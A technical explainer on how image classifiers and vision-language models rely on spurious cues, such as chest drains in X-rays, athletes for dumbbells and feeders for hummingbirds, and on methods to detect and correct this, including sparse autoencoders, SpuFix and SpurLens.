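The term b is a constant, and a_i is how strongly feature i is present. Fel and colleagues used a list of 12,288 features, 16 times the number of activations, and allowed at most 64 to be active at each position in the picture. Training minimizes the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.

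Limiting the number of active features makes them easier to interpret. For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The pattern (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If only one feature can be active, the autoencoder has to use the third. Patterns that recur in the X-rays, such as a tube crossing the lung, tend to get their own directions because the autoencoder can then rebuild them with few active features. Some directions may still not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

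The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the X-rays with collapsed lungs from the others. Because every collapsed lung in training came with a drain, this shortlist mixed signs of the disease with signs of the treatment. For each feature, they gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five X-rays on which the feature was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted. The model described the images and scored the feature from 0 to 10, without access to the feature's statistics or any drain labels.

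They ran this with two sets of instructions. The first was to check whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. The second was to check whether a feature marked anything that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 from the first list. The second list included features for drains, heart monitor leads, lettering and the borders of the picture.

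The researchers then turned the chosen features into directions for the penalty. They ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly the features appeared, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. They paired X-rays from the top 40% of each ranking with X-rays from the bottom 40%, and took the average difference in activations. Ranking the two groups separately keeps the disease out of that difference. They added further directions in which the paired X-rays varied, which makes sense because a drain can enter on either side and at different angles. Eight directions worked better than one. Finally, they trained the linear layer with the reliance penalty from the Waterbirds experiment, applied to all of these directions.

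Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of lung and drain was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same layer was trained on balanced data. With directions from the language model's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result.

A related method had already worked for text. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* describes how Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender always matched profession. Its accuracy on an unbiased set was 63%, and rose to 93% after they removed the unwanted autoencoder features and trained it further. In the post's own experiments, which skipped the further training, removing 55 features gave 88.5%, and removing only the 10 closest to the words themselves gave 85.6%. Cues found in a few individual words are among the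 easiest to identify, and a tube across the chest may be the closest equivalent in an X-ray.

### How much the search had to be told

The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each of the four groups, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If a network gets 14 of 25 right, or 56%, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 37% to 73%. Small differences between the penalty and balanced training could therefore easily be due to chance. The accuracy is also low, since flipping a coin would get about half of each group right. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the networks rely less on the shortcut than that they can detect the disease well enough to be useful.

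Both versions of the instructions contained substantial hints. The version about tubes included the fact that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, so it tested whether the language model could recognize a known cue among 120 features. Fel and colleagues describe the other version as generic, and it never mentioned drains. But its list of possible spurious features included medical devices, a category that covers chest drains, along with borders, lettering and the patient's position. It also described what real evidence of a collapsed lung looks like. The model may already have known about the drain shortcut, which had been in the medical literature for years.

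The experiment also used drain labels in less obvious ways. The 600 X-rays from which the researchers built the directions contained equal numbers from each combination of lung condition and drain, including collapsed lungs without drains. The language model didn't receive the labels, but assembling the set required them. The researchers also used worst-group accuracy on another 100 labelled patients to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. A hospital that didn't know about the drain couldn't balance the X-rays or measure worst-group accuracy in this way.

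The general instructions turned up cues that nobody had planted, such as the heart-monitor leads and the borders. It is unknown whether the classifier relied on these cues or whether penalizing them helped, because the four test groups differ only in the condition of the lung and the presence of a drain.

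## A search for spurious features across all of ImageNet

The chest-drain experiment concerned one disease and a cue that radiologists already knew about. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and nobody knows in advance which of them have a spurious feature like the dumbbell's arms. Two research groups have searched ImageNet class by class. Both looked at the activations just below the logits and asked people to judge what those activations respond to.

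### Asking a crowd about single activations

Singla and Feizi started with an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because the activations of such networks tend to respond to things a person can recognize. The layer below the logits has 2,048 activations, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked them. The importance of activation j for class i is

importance = w_ij × (average of φ_j over the training pictures that the network labels i)

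which is the average number of points that the activation adds to the class's logit. They kept the top five for each class.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the five photographs that raised each activation the most, along with heat maps and copies altered to raise it further. They also saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs. Five workers judged whether each activation responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used.

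This first study covered 232 classes and 1,160 activations. The workers marked 160 activations in 93 classes as spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they marked all five activations as spurious.

These judgments concern the robust network, so Singla and Feizi ran a second test on an ordinary ResNet-50. For each activation they took the 65 training photographs of the class that excited it most and added noise where the heat map was bright:

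x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, m is the heat map with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. With σ = 0.25, a person can still recognize everything in the picture. The network's accuracy fell sharply for some classes:

| Class | Region with noise | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| space bar | neighbouring keys | 46.15 |
| band aid | fingers | 41.54 |
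| plate | food | 32.31 |
| butterfly | flowers | 21.54 |
| potter's wheel | vase | 21.54 |

The fall in accuracy for "band aid" means that the network misclassified 27 more of the 65 photographs. For "drake", a male duck, its accuracy was initially 95.4%. Adding noise to spurious regions such as the water lowered this by more than 40 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by less than 5.

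Noise is an imperfect way to remove a cue. Fingers touch the bandage, and a soft heat map can extend onto it, so some of the 41.54 points may come from damage to the band aid. The extreme cases also aren't typical. Averaged over classes, noise did about as much harm in core regions as in spurious ones for all four ordinary networks in the study. Like a photograph of a dumbbell on a rack, the test keeps the object in the picture, so it can't show whether fingers alone would get the label "band aid".

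### Sorting the photographs

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the crowd study to all 1,000 classes. The workers judged 5,000 pairs of a class and an activation, and marked 630 pairs across 357 classes as spurious.

The researchers also found a way to measure reliance without altering any photographs. They gave each photograph x in a class a score for how strongly the class's spurious cues appear in it:

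spuriosity(x) = average of (r_i(x) − μ_i)/σ_i

The average is over the activations that the workers marked as spurious for that class. Here r_i(x) is the strength of activation i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Sorting the otter photographs by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring test photographs indicates how much a network depends on the spurious cues.

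All 89 networks they tested did worse on the photographs without the cues, by 10 to 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between networks, and classes with large gaps in one network tended to have large gaps in others (average correlation 0.69). Moayeri and colleagues conclude that reliance on the cues depends far more on the training pictures than on the training method. Nearly all the networks had learned from the same pictures, so some agreement was to be expected. An otter on land may also be harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to the missing water, just as a collapsed lung without a drain may be harder to spot because the collapse is smaller.

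In 15.7% of the classes the gap went the other way. Networks were 54.2 points less accurate on the "car wheel" photographs with the strongest cue, the body of a car. ImageNet has several classes for cars, so a network gives a photograph of a whole car one of those labels instead. Many of these photographs show two objects but the label names only one, so some of the errors are faults in the labelling.

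The sorted photographs can also supply counterexamples. The researchers retrained only the last layer of five networks on the 100 photographs with the weakest cues in each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap to less than 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

### Splitting the logit into contributions

Searching with single activations is imprecise. There are 2,048 activations for 1,000 classes, so many serve several classes, and the top five for a class often respond to the same photographs. For "badger", three of the five had the same top photographs. For "groom", four of the five picked out nearly the same scene, yet the workers marked three as spurious and one as core. None of the top five for "hummingbird" revealed the bird feeder.

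Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of activations. They first multiplied each activation by its weight for class k:

ψ_j(x) = w_kj φ_j(x)

The list ψ(x) records how many points each activation adds, and the logit is the sum of the list plus a constant b_k. They computed this list for every training photograph of the class, subtracted the average list ψ̄, and applied principal component analysis. This finds the direction v_1 along which the lists vary most, then the direction v_2, perpendicular to the first, along which they vary most in what remains, and so on. The contribution of direction l to the logit is

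α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l)

and the logit is exactly

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + Σ_j ψ̄_j + b_k

Suppose there are only two activations, with the average list (2, 1), the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and b_k = 0. A photograph with the list (9, 2) differs from the average by (7, 1), which is 5 units along each direction. The entries of the two directions sum to 1.4 and 0.2, so the contributions are 5 × 1.4 = 7 and 5 × 0.2 = 1. The entries of the average list sum to 3, and adding this to the contributions gives 11, the same as 9 + 2.

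Because the directions are perpendicular, they tend to pick out different groups of photographs. The second direction for "hummingbird" responded to the red feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

The researchers used a form of feature visualization to see what a direction responds to. They started from a plain grey image and changed it over 200 steps to raise α_l, with a limit on the total change. They too used a robust network, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. Starting from grey has an advantage over altering photographs, as the crowd study did, because those photographs already contained the cue.

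They generated pictures for 128 directions in each class and kept the ten that got the highest probability for the class. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated picture, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and their Grad-CAM heat maps. A direction counted as spurious only if the generated picture showed mainly something other than the class object, all five photographs showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Each class took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 directions marked as spurious and confirmed 322 of them, in 233 classes.

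This is about half the number in the crowd study, but Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful cues and set stricter conditions. Their search, like other tests for cues that work alone, would miss a classifier that recognizes a dumbbell only when an arm is also present.

### Athletes without dumbbells

A generated picture is only a hint, so the researchers looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They sorted the 9 million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by α_l and inspected the top of the list. They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 classes and named the result Spurious ImageNet. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the class object was absent, and at least two of four networks had to assign the class label anyway.

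"Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes, and its spurious feature is an athlete. The crowd study had reported no spurious feature for this class. The list also includes bent arms for "hair spray" and bare arms for "potter's wheel".

So there are at least 75 photographs of athletes with no dumbbell that two or more networks labelled "dumbbell". What Google's team guessed in 2015 suggested that a network would miss a dumbbell on a rack. These later networks made the opposite error by applying the label when only the athlete was present, which makes the athlete a harmful spurious feature.

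The photographs don't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only those that two networks had already misclassified. They also don't isolate the effect of the arm, since a photograph of an athlete includes sports clothes, a pose and often a gym. And they don't show whether the same networks recognize a dumbbell on its own.

A small test gives a rough idea of how often these errors occur for three other classes. The researchers gathered ten photographs of each cue without using a network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the 10 feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the 10 canal scenes and buildings "gondola", and 7 of the 10 US flags "flagpole". This network's accuracy on ImageNet is unusually low, at 57.4%, so a better one would probably make fewer such errors.

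The feeder can determine the label even when another object is in plain view. Four networks labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers also used an image generator, guided by the relevant direction, to add graffiti to pictures of stone walls, and the robust network changed its label from "stone wall" to "freight car".

### Scoring a network

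To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues computed an AUC for each class. Here, the AUC is how often a network gives a test photograph of the class a higher class probability than a photograph that shows only the cue. For example, if four photographs of hummingbirds get 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four of feeders get 0.97, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, the hummingbird scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A network that didn't use the feeder should get 1, because the feeder photographs contain no birds.

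These are some of the averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and the last column shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction that the researchers developed:

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
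| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 | 0.931 |

More varied training pictures helped the vision transformer considerably. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Some of the benefit disappeared when the network went back to the 1,000 ordinary classes. For a few classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", the AUC could still be as low as 0.5. For the robust ResNet-50, "flagpole" had an AUC of 0.279, so flags without a pole usually got a higher flagpole score than actual flagpoles did.

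Small differences between networks deserve some caution, because the four networks that helped to choose the photographs are at a disadvantage.

A good AUC can be misleading too, since it depends only on the order of the scores. If every hummingbird got at least 0.95 and every feeder got between 0.6 and 0.9, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the network would still label every feeder "hummingbird". For "quill", whose cue is handwriting, a version of ConvNeXt-L with extra training on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93, yet it labelled most of the pictures of handwriting "quill". The share is 71% in the paper's text and 76% in a caption, but "quill" is the top prediction printed under 62 of the 75 pictures, or 83%.

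### The puck and other small objects

"Puck" was worse, with an AUC of 0.69, and the network gave that label to all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a puck. In the training photographs, the puck is tiny or out of sight, while the players and the boards of the rink fill the frame. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the puck. That is plausible, but the 75 photographs show only that the network can assign the label without a puck in the image. Testing whether it recognizes a puck would require a photograph of one outside a rink, such as on a table.

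Size has a large effect in general. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with an inpainting program, and pasted the object back at different sizes, either on its own background or on one chosen at random. A ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on ordinary test photographs did as follows with the object in the centre:

| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Random background |
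|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |

When the background changed, the network kept about 70% of its accuracy on the largest objects but less than a quarter on the smallest. The pasted objects are rectangles with visible edges, and shrinking them also removes detail, but these faults affect both columns. A dumbbell in a photograph of a whole weightlifter may well take up only 6% of the picture.

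A different measurement also singles out the puck. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used the fact that a vision transformer can process a picture with some patches missing. They removed the 196 patches one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. Their main score is

(largest fall from a patch outside the object's box) / (largest fall from a patch inside it)

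so a value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box that annotators drew around the object. They applied this to three transformers with the same architecture but different training. Among photographs that all three classified correctly, the three classes with the highest averages were the same each time: "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", with values between 2.6 and 5.0.

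Each transformer's average over these photographs was below 1, but the averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.68, so the training method mattered. This is compatible with the finding that networks agree on which classes are worst.

Leaving patches out avoids the artificial grey squares of older methods, and nobody has to name a cue. But the method requires a box around every object, and a box around a held dumbbell would again include the hand. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that covers many patches, because the remaining patches still show it.

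### Removing a cue's contribution

Once a person has marked a direction as spurious, SpuFix subtracts its contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive:

f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious directions of class k. In the example with two activations, if the first direction is spurious, the logit drops from 11 to 4. Nobody has to retrain the network or label more photographs. For a different network, the method looks for the direction in that network's activations that rises and falls most closely with α_l over the training photographs of the class, and trims that instead.

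The correction raised the robust ResNet-50's AUC for "bookshop" from 0.332 to 0.932 and its average from 0.630 to 0.763. Most other networks gained much less, about 0.01 for the vision transformers in the table, and lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. Since the researchers used the same α_l to choose the photographs and to correct the network, the improvement could be partly circular. The 30 photographs gathered without any network are a fairer test. The robust network misclassified 21 of them before the correction and 7 after.

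The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of that loss as an improvement, because cropping often removes the puck or the balance beam from a test photograph, and the network could then have been right only by using the surroundings. SpuFix makes such a network less likely to predict "puck", but it can't improve the network's ability to recognize the puck itself. If a classifier labels dumbbells only when an arm is present, removing the arm's contribution would make it miss the held dumbbells as well.

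### Searches with less labelling or less access

Thirteen hours of work is not much for 1,000 classes, but the search also required the network's weights, its training photographs and a person who could recognize a suspicious cue. More recent methods try to work without some of these.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, aim to remove the human judgment. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder describes a transformer's activations with a limited number of features and predicts what later layers will compute from them. They can then read the connection between two features from the transcoder's weights, without running the model on any picture, and they multiply that connection by how often the two features are active together. When they replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values,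 CLIP's accuracy on 50 classes fell from 60% to 22%. Replacing random features did not lower accuracy.

To find spurious cues, they look for features that have a strong connection to the class but are rarely active in photographs of it. In an ImageNet transformer, they found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which people had already identified as spurious cues. They show only these two classes, and a person still has to look at the photographs to name each feature.

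The criterion would also fail on the dumbbell. It counts a feature as "causal" if the feature has a strong connection to the class and is often active in photographs of the class. If most dumbbell photographs contain an arm, the search would count the arm as a real property of the dumbbell, because frequency can't distinguish part of an object from something that usually appears with it.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires even less access. It uses only the classifier's output probabilities, which are all that a customer of a commercial service would see. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability. This is a form of feature visualization that optimizes words instead of pixels. The program also takes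 single words from its best descriptions and records their scores, which comes close to testing a cue alone.

They ran the search on 30 ImageNet classes. The words it found had an average similarity to the true class name of 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. These scores show that the search finds the right subject, but they don't measure how many spurious cues it found. Waterbirds provides better evidence. There, the search produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Using such words to sort the training pictures into groups, and then training on the worst group, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with the true groups.

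Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, and a class can take up to 1,000 steps, or just over four hours. Covering all of ImageNet could take almost six months on that equipment, although the search stops early when it succeeds. The generator is also a weak point because it may draw an athlete holding a dumbbell when asked only for an athlete, and the classifier would then be right to detect a dumbbell.

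Other searches also use generated pictures. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) shows examples in which an object from outside ImageNet's classes makes a network miss a clearly visible object from one of those classes and choose a class that isn't in the picture. Large vision transformers made such errors too. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* checks its conclusions by predicting how the network will respond to new test cases, and revises them if the predictions are wrong.

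The cleanest comparison would change only the cue in a picture. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, come close to this with a generator whose internal settings each control roughly one property of a picture. They change one setting, measure how far the classifier's logit moves, and use a vision-language model to judge whether the property matters for the task. They count the property as spurious if it doesn't matter but the logit moves a lot. A glasses classifier's confidence fell when they changed the person's eyebrows or the sunlight. The settings overlap somewhat, so a change to the glasses can also alter the eyebrows slightly. The method also needs a generator trained on the same kind of picture as the classifier, which is easier to obtain for faces than for a collection as varied as ImageNet.

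## Models that answer questions about pictures

A user can give a vision-language model a photograph and ask in ordinary words whether there is a dumbbell in it. The model also answers in words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes.

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model uses the converted patches and the question to compute a probability for every possible next word, including "yes" and "no". Developers typically train the encoder on a vast number of captioned pictures, then train the combined system on pictures with questions and answers.

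Captions might help a model distinguish the dumbbell from the person holding it, because "a man lifting a dumbbell" has separate words for the man and the dumbbell. But people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. The language model has also learned from text, where dumbbells and gyms are often mentioned together, so it could add its own bias.

### Two gaps

*SpurLens* looks for cues that mislead such models, with very little human labour. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 things that commonly appear with it. GPT-4 then answers further questions used to rule out candidates that are part of the object, look too much like it or, like sunlight, are hard to locate. An object detector, OWLv2, then scores every photograph for each remaining cue.

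The researchers sort the photographs by this score, much as Moayeri and colleagues sorted otters by the water around them. They take the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring photographs for ImageNet classes, or 100 of each for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then ask the model about the object in three wordings and count how often it answers "yes".

They do this once with photographs that contain the object and once with photographs that don't, which gives two measures:

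recognition gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

A hallucination here is a report of an object that isn't in the picture. With the arm as the cue, the four rules from the invented test set would have these gaps, in percentage points:

| Rule | Recognition gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|
| dumbbell | 0 | 0 |
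| arm | 100 | 100 |
| either | 0 | 100 |
| both | 100 | 0 |

Every rule has a different pair of gaps, so the two measures together identify the rule.

Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it falsely detected one seven times as often when the picture was a street scene as when it was a random picture.

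These are the averages over the COCO classes, using the cue with the largest gap for each class (figures are percentages of "yes" answers):

| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

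All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent, and reported absent objects at least four times as often when the cue was present. A yes-or-no question might encourage a "yes", so the researchers also asked Qwen2-VL to describe the pictures. It mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without.

### The dumbbell's row

The ImageNet tests used the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. The largest gaps for the dumbbell were:

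| Model | Cue with the largest recognition gap | Recognition gap | Largest hallucination gap (weight plate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | kettlebell | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | yoga block | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | fitness tracker | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | floor tiles | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | yoga block | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Each percentage used to calculate a gap is based on 150 answers, from 50 photographs and three wordings. A gap of 6.0 points is nine answers, which could come from three photographs, and a gap of 2.0 points is three answers, which could come from just one. That photograph might contain a dumbbell, since ImageNet usually labels only one object per photograph and weight plates are often near dumbbells.

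Choosing the largest of many gaps also inflates the result. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of dumbbells regardless of what else is in the photograph. The difference between two random sets of 50 photographs then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 50) ≈ 4.4 points

and the largest of 16 such differences will average about 7.7 points, although no cue has any effect. The researchers ran a check of this kind. When they sorted the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, it averaged 5.0 to 9.4 points over the 100 classes, depending on the model. For LLaVA-1.6 and GPT-4o-mini, the dumbbell's gap is smaller than the random average. The check supports the method over many classes, where the average gaps were 6.7 to 17.7 points, but it gives little reason to believe that yoga blocks matter to GPT-4o-mini.

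Comparing the paper with an earlier version shows how much the list of candidate cues matters. In the earlier version, the dumbbell's largest recognition gap was 0.7 points for Qwen2-VL, with an exercise ball as the cue, and 2.7 points for GPT-4o-mini, with a fitness tracker. In the later version, different cues produced the largest gaps, which were 6.0 points for both models.

The published tables list only the winning cue for each model, so they don't show whether GPT-4 ever proposed an arm or a hand for the dumbbell. The absence of arms from the dumbbell's row is therefore no evidence that these models have stopped using them. The method does allow people and body parts as cues, and the winning cues for other classes include skin for "Band-Aid" and a gymnast for "balance beam".

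The fitness tracker detector may actually have been responding to arms. ImageNet's photographs date from around 2010, when hardly anybody wore a tracker on the wrist, so the detector probably gave its highest scores to watches, wristbands or bare wrists. If so, Llama-3.2 recognized dumbbells more often when the photograph showed a wrist. I would hesitate to call this the 2015 problem again, because a photograph that shows a wrist clearly is often a close-up, in which the dumbbell is also larger and may be easier to recognize.

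### Changing the picture instead of sorting it

Close-ups can distort comparisons between photographs sorted by whether a cue is visible. The five models' recognition rates for dogs were 14 to 30 points higher when the photograph showed a collar, but collars are easiest to see on dogs near the camera, so closeness may explain part of the gap. The detector's errors seem to be a smaller problem. People agreed with the detector on about nine photographs in ten, and for 20 pairs of object and cue, gaps based on human labels closely matched those based on the detector (a correlation of 0.988).

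*SpurLens* removed the object from each picture but kept its surroundings, by deleting the patches that contained the object before they reached the vision encoder. On COCO, the three models tested still reported the missing object in 35% to 40% of the pictures with the strongest cues and in 15% to 16% of those with the weakest. Some of these answers may come from the shape of the hole left by the deleted patches, which roughly follows the object's outline. Two of the models also answered "yes" about 4% to 6% of the time for an entirely black picture, and those answers can't be due to anything in the picture.

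*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher rates for LLaVA-1.6. The model reported the absent object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only the background, 64.8% of those in which a program had painted over the object, and 56.0% of those that showed only the cue. Further training designed to weaken spurious correlations lowered these rates to between 12% and 23%. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also uses an inpainting program to separate objects that usually occur together, and measures the effect on models' answers.

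Another approach leaves the picture alone and changes the question. For each picture, *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) asks about an object that is present, a random object that is absent, and an absent object that usually accompanies what the picture shows. It chooses the last of these by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two objects occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

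PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

In the invented test set, 10% of the pictures show a dumbbell, 10.4% show an arm and 9.5% show both. Dumbbells and arms therefore appear together about 9.1 times as often as they would by chance (0.095 / (0.10 × 0.104) ≈ 9.1), so a picture of an arm without a dumbbell would be a good one for a trick question about dumbbells. Models did well when asked about objects that were present or absent objects chosen at random, but worse when asked about plausible absent objects. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain this, because it would also have produced errors on the random objects.

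### Do captions reduce the reliance on context?

In the usual tests, CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, seemed much less dependent on misleading cues than classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had built these tests around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. For their own collection, CounterAnimal, they sorted photographs of animals by background and kept, for each animal, two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly. Other CLIP models also did worse on the same backgrounds, while the choice of background had little effect on ImageNet classifiers.

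CounterAnimal's photographs were selected using CLIP's mistakes, so this result has the opposite bias to the tests the paper criticized. Neither kind of test can show which models rely on context more overall. CounterAnimal does show that training on captions doesn't remove this reliance, and that a model can pass a test built around another model's shortcuts while having shortcuts of its own.

*SpurLens* also tested models on two older image collections, though the models hadn't been trained for either task. On photographs of celebrities, Qwen2-VL recognized blond hair in 96.6% of blond men. Its worst group was women whose hair wasn't blond, where it scored 74.8%, though many of the labels are debatable. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had scored 37.8% on its worst group.

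Waterbirds gave a less favourable result. The researchers defined "waterbird" in the question by listing the species, and got these accuracies:

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

For comparison, the ResNet-50s with ordinary training and well-chosen settings got 60% to 75% in their worst group. The pasted birds look unnatural, and the word "waterbird" may make the water seem relevant, so the problem is probably smaller for ordinary photographs than in the table.

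Results on the two collections suggest that broad training helps most with a coincidence found in only one collection, such as a shortage of blond men. It is unlikely to remove an association that also holds in photographs from elsewhere, such as that between hydrants and streets or between dumbbells and arms.

The bias might come from the language model, so the researchers tested the vision encoder separately. They trained a simple linear classifier on its output for each of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. The average recognition gap was about 6 points, close to the 5.9 for Qwen2-VL as a whole. They conclude that the encoder is already biased. But Kirichenko and colleagues showed with Waterbirds that a linear classifier can also learn a bias from its own training photographs, even when the encoder's output would support a better rule. The gap changed with the choice of training photographs,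 so this experiment doesn't clearly separate the encoder's bias from the classifier's.

### Warning the model

Unlike an ordinary classifier, these models accept instructions, so one could simply tell them to ignore the cue. The researchers tried several ways of doing this. The results for LLaVA-1.6, in percentages of "yes" answers, were:

| Instruction | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
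|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain question | 91.4 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| look for key details and beware of the background | 99.2 | 91.2 | 24.6 | 5.8 |
| describe the picture first, then answer | 89.3 | 72.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| warning that names the strongest cue | 89.6 | 82.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Warning the model about the background raised all four figures, so it found more objects but also invented about twice as many. Asking it to describe the picture first lowered all four. Both instructions mainly changed how readily the model answered "yes". Naming the strongest cue, which requires already knowing it, reduced hallucinations slightly but also made the model miss a few more objects.

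### How current the evidence is

Most of these measurements come from small open models. Those in *SpurLens* have 7 to 11 billion weights, and LLaVA-1.6, which also appears in the 2026 work on unlearning, dates from early 2024. The newer Qwen3.5, from February 2026, had a smaller average recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but a larger one on the 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). The researchers warn against using their gaps to rank models, partly because the winning cue differs between models.

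They also tested a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on the 15 classes with strong cues. Its largest gaps included 22.7 points for a gymnast's horizontal bar, where the cue was a foam pit, and 12.0 points for a hockey puck, where the cue was an ice rink. These figures have the same upward bias as the dumbbell's, but 22.7 points is well above what random sorting usually gave. *SPELUNKA* (2026), from October, still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, and searches for them without having to be given an object to ask about. The strongest models of late 2026 are not measured here and may do considerably better.
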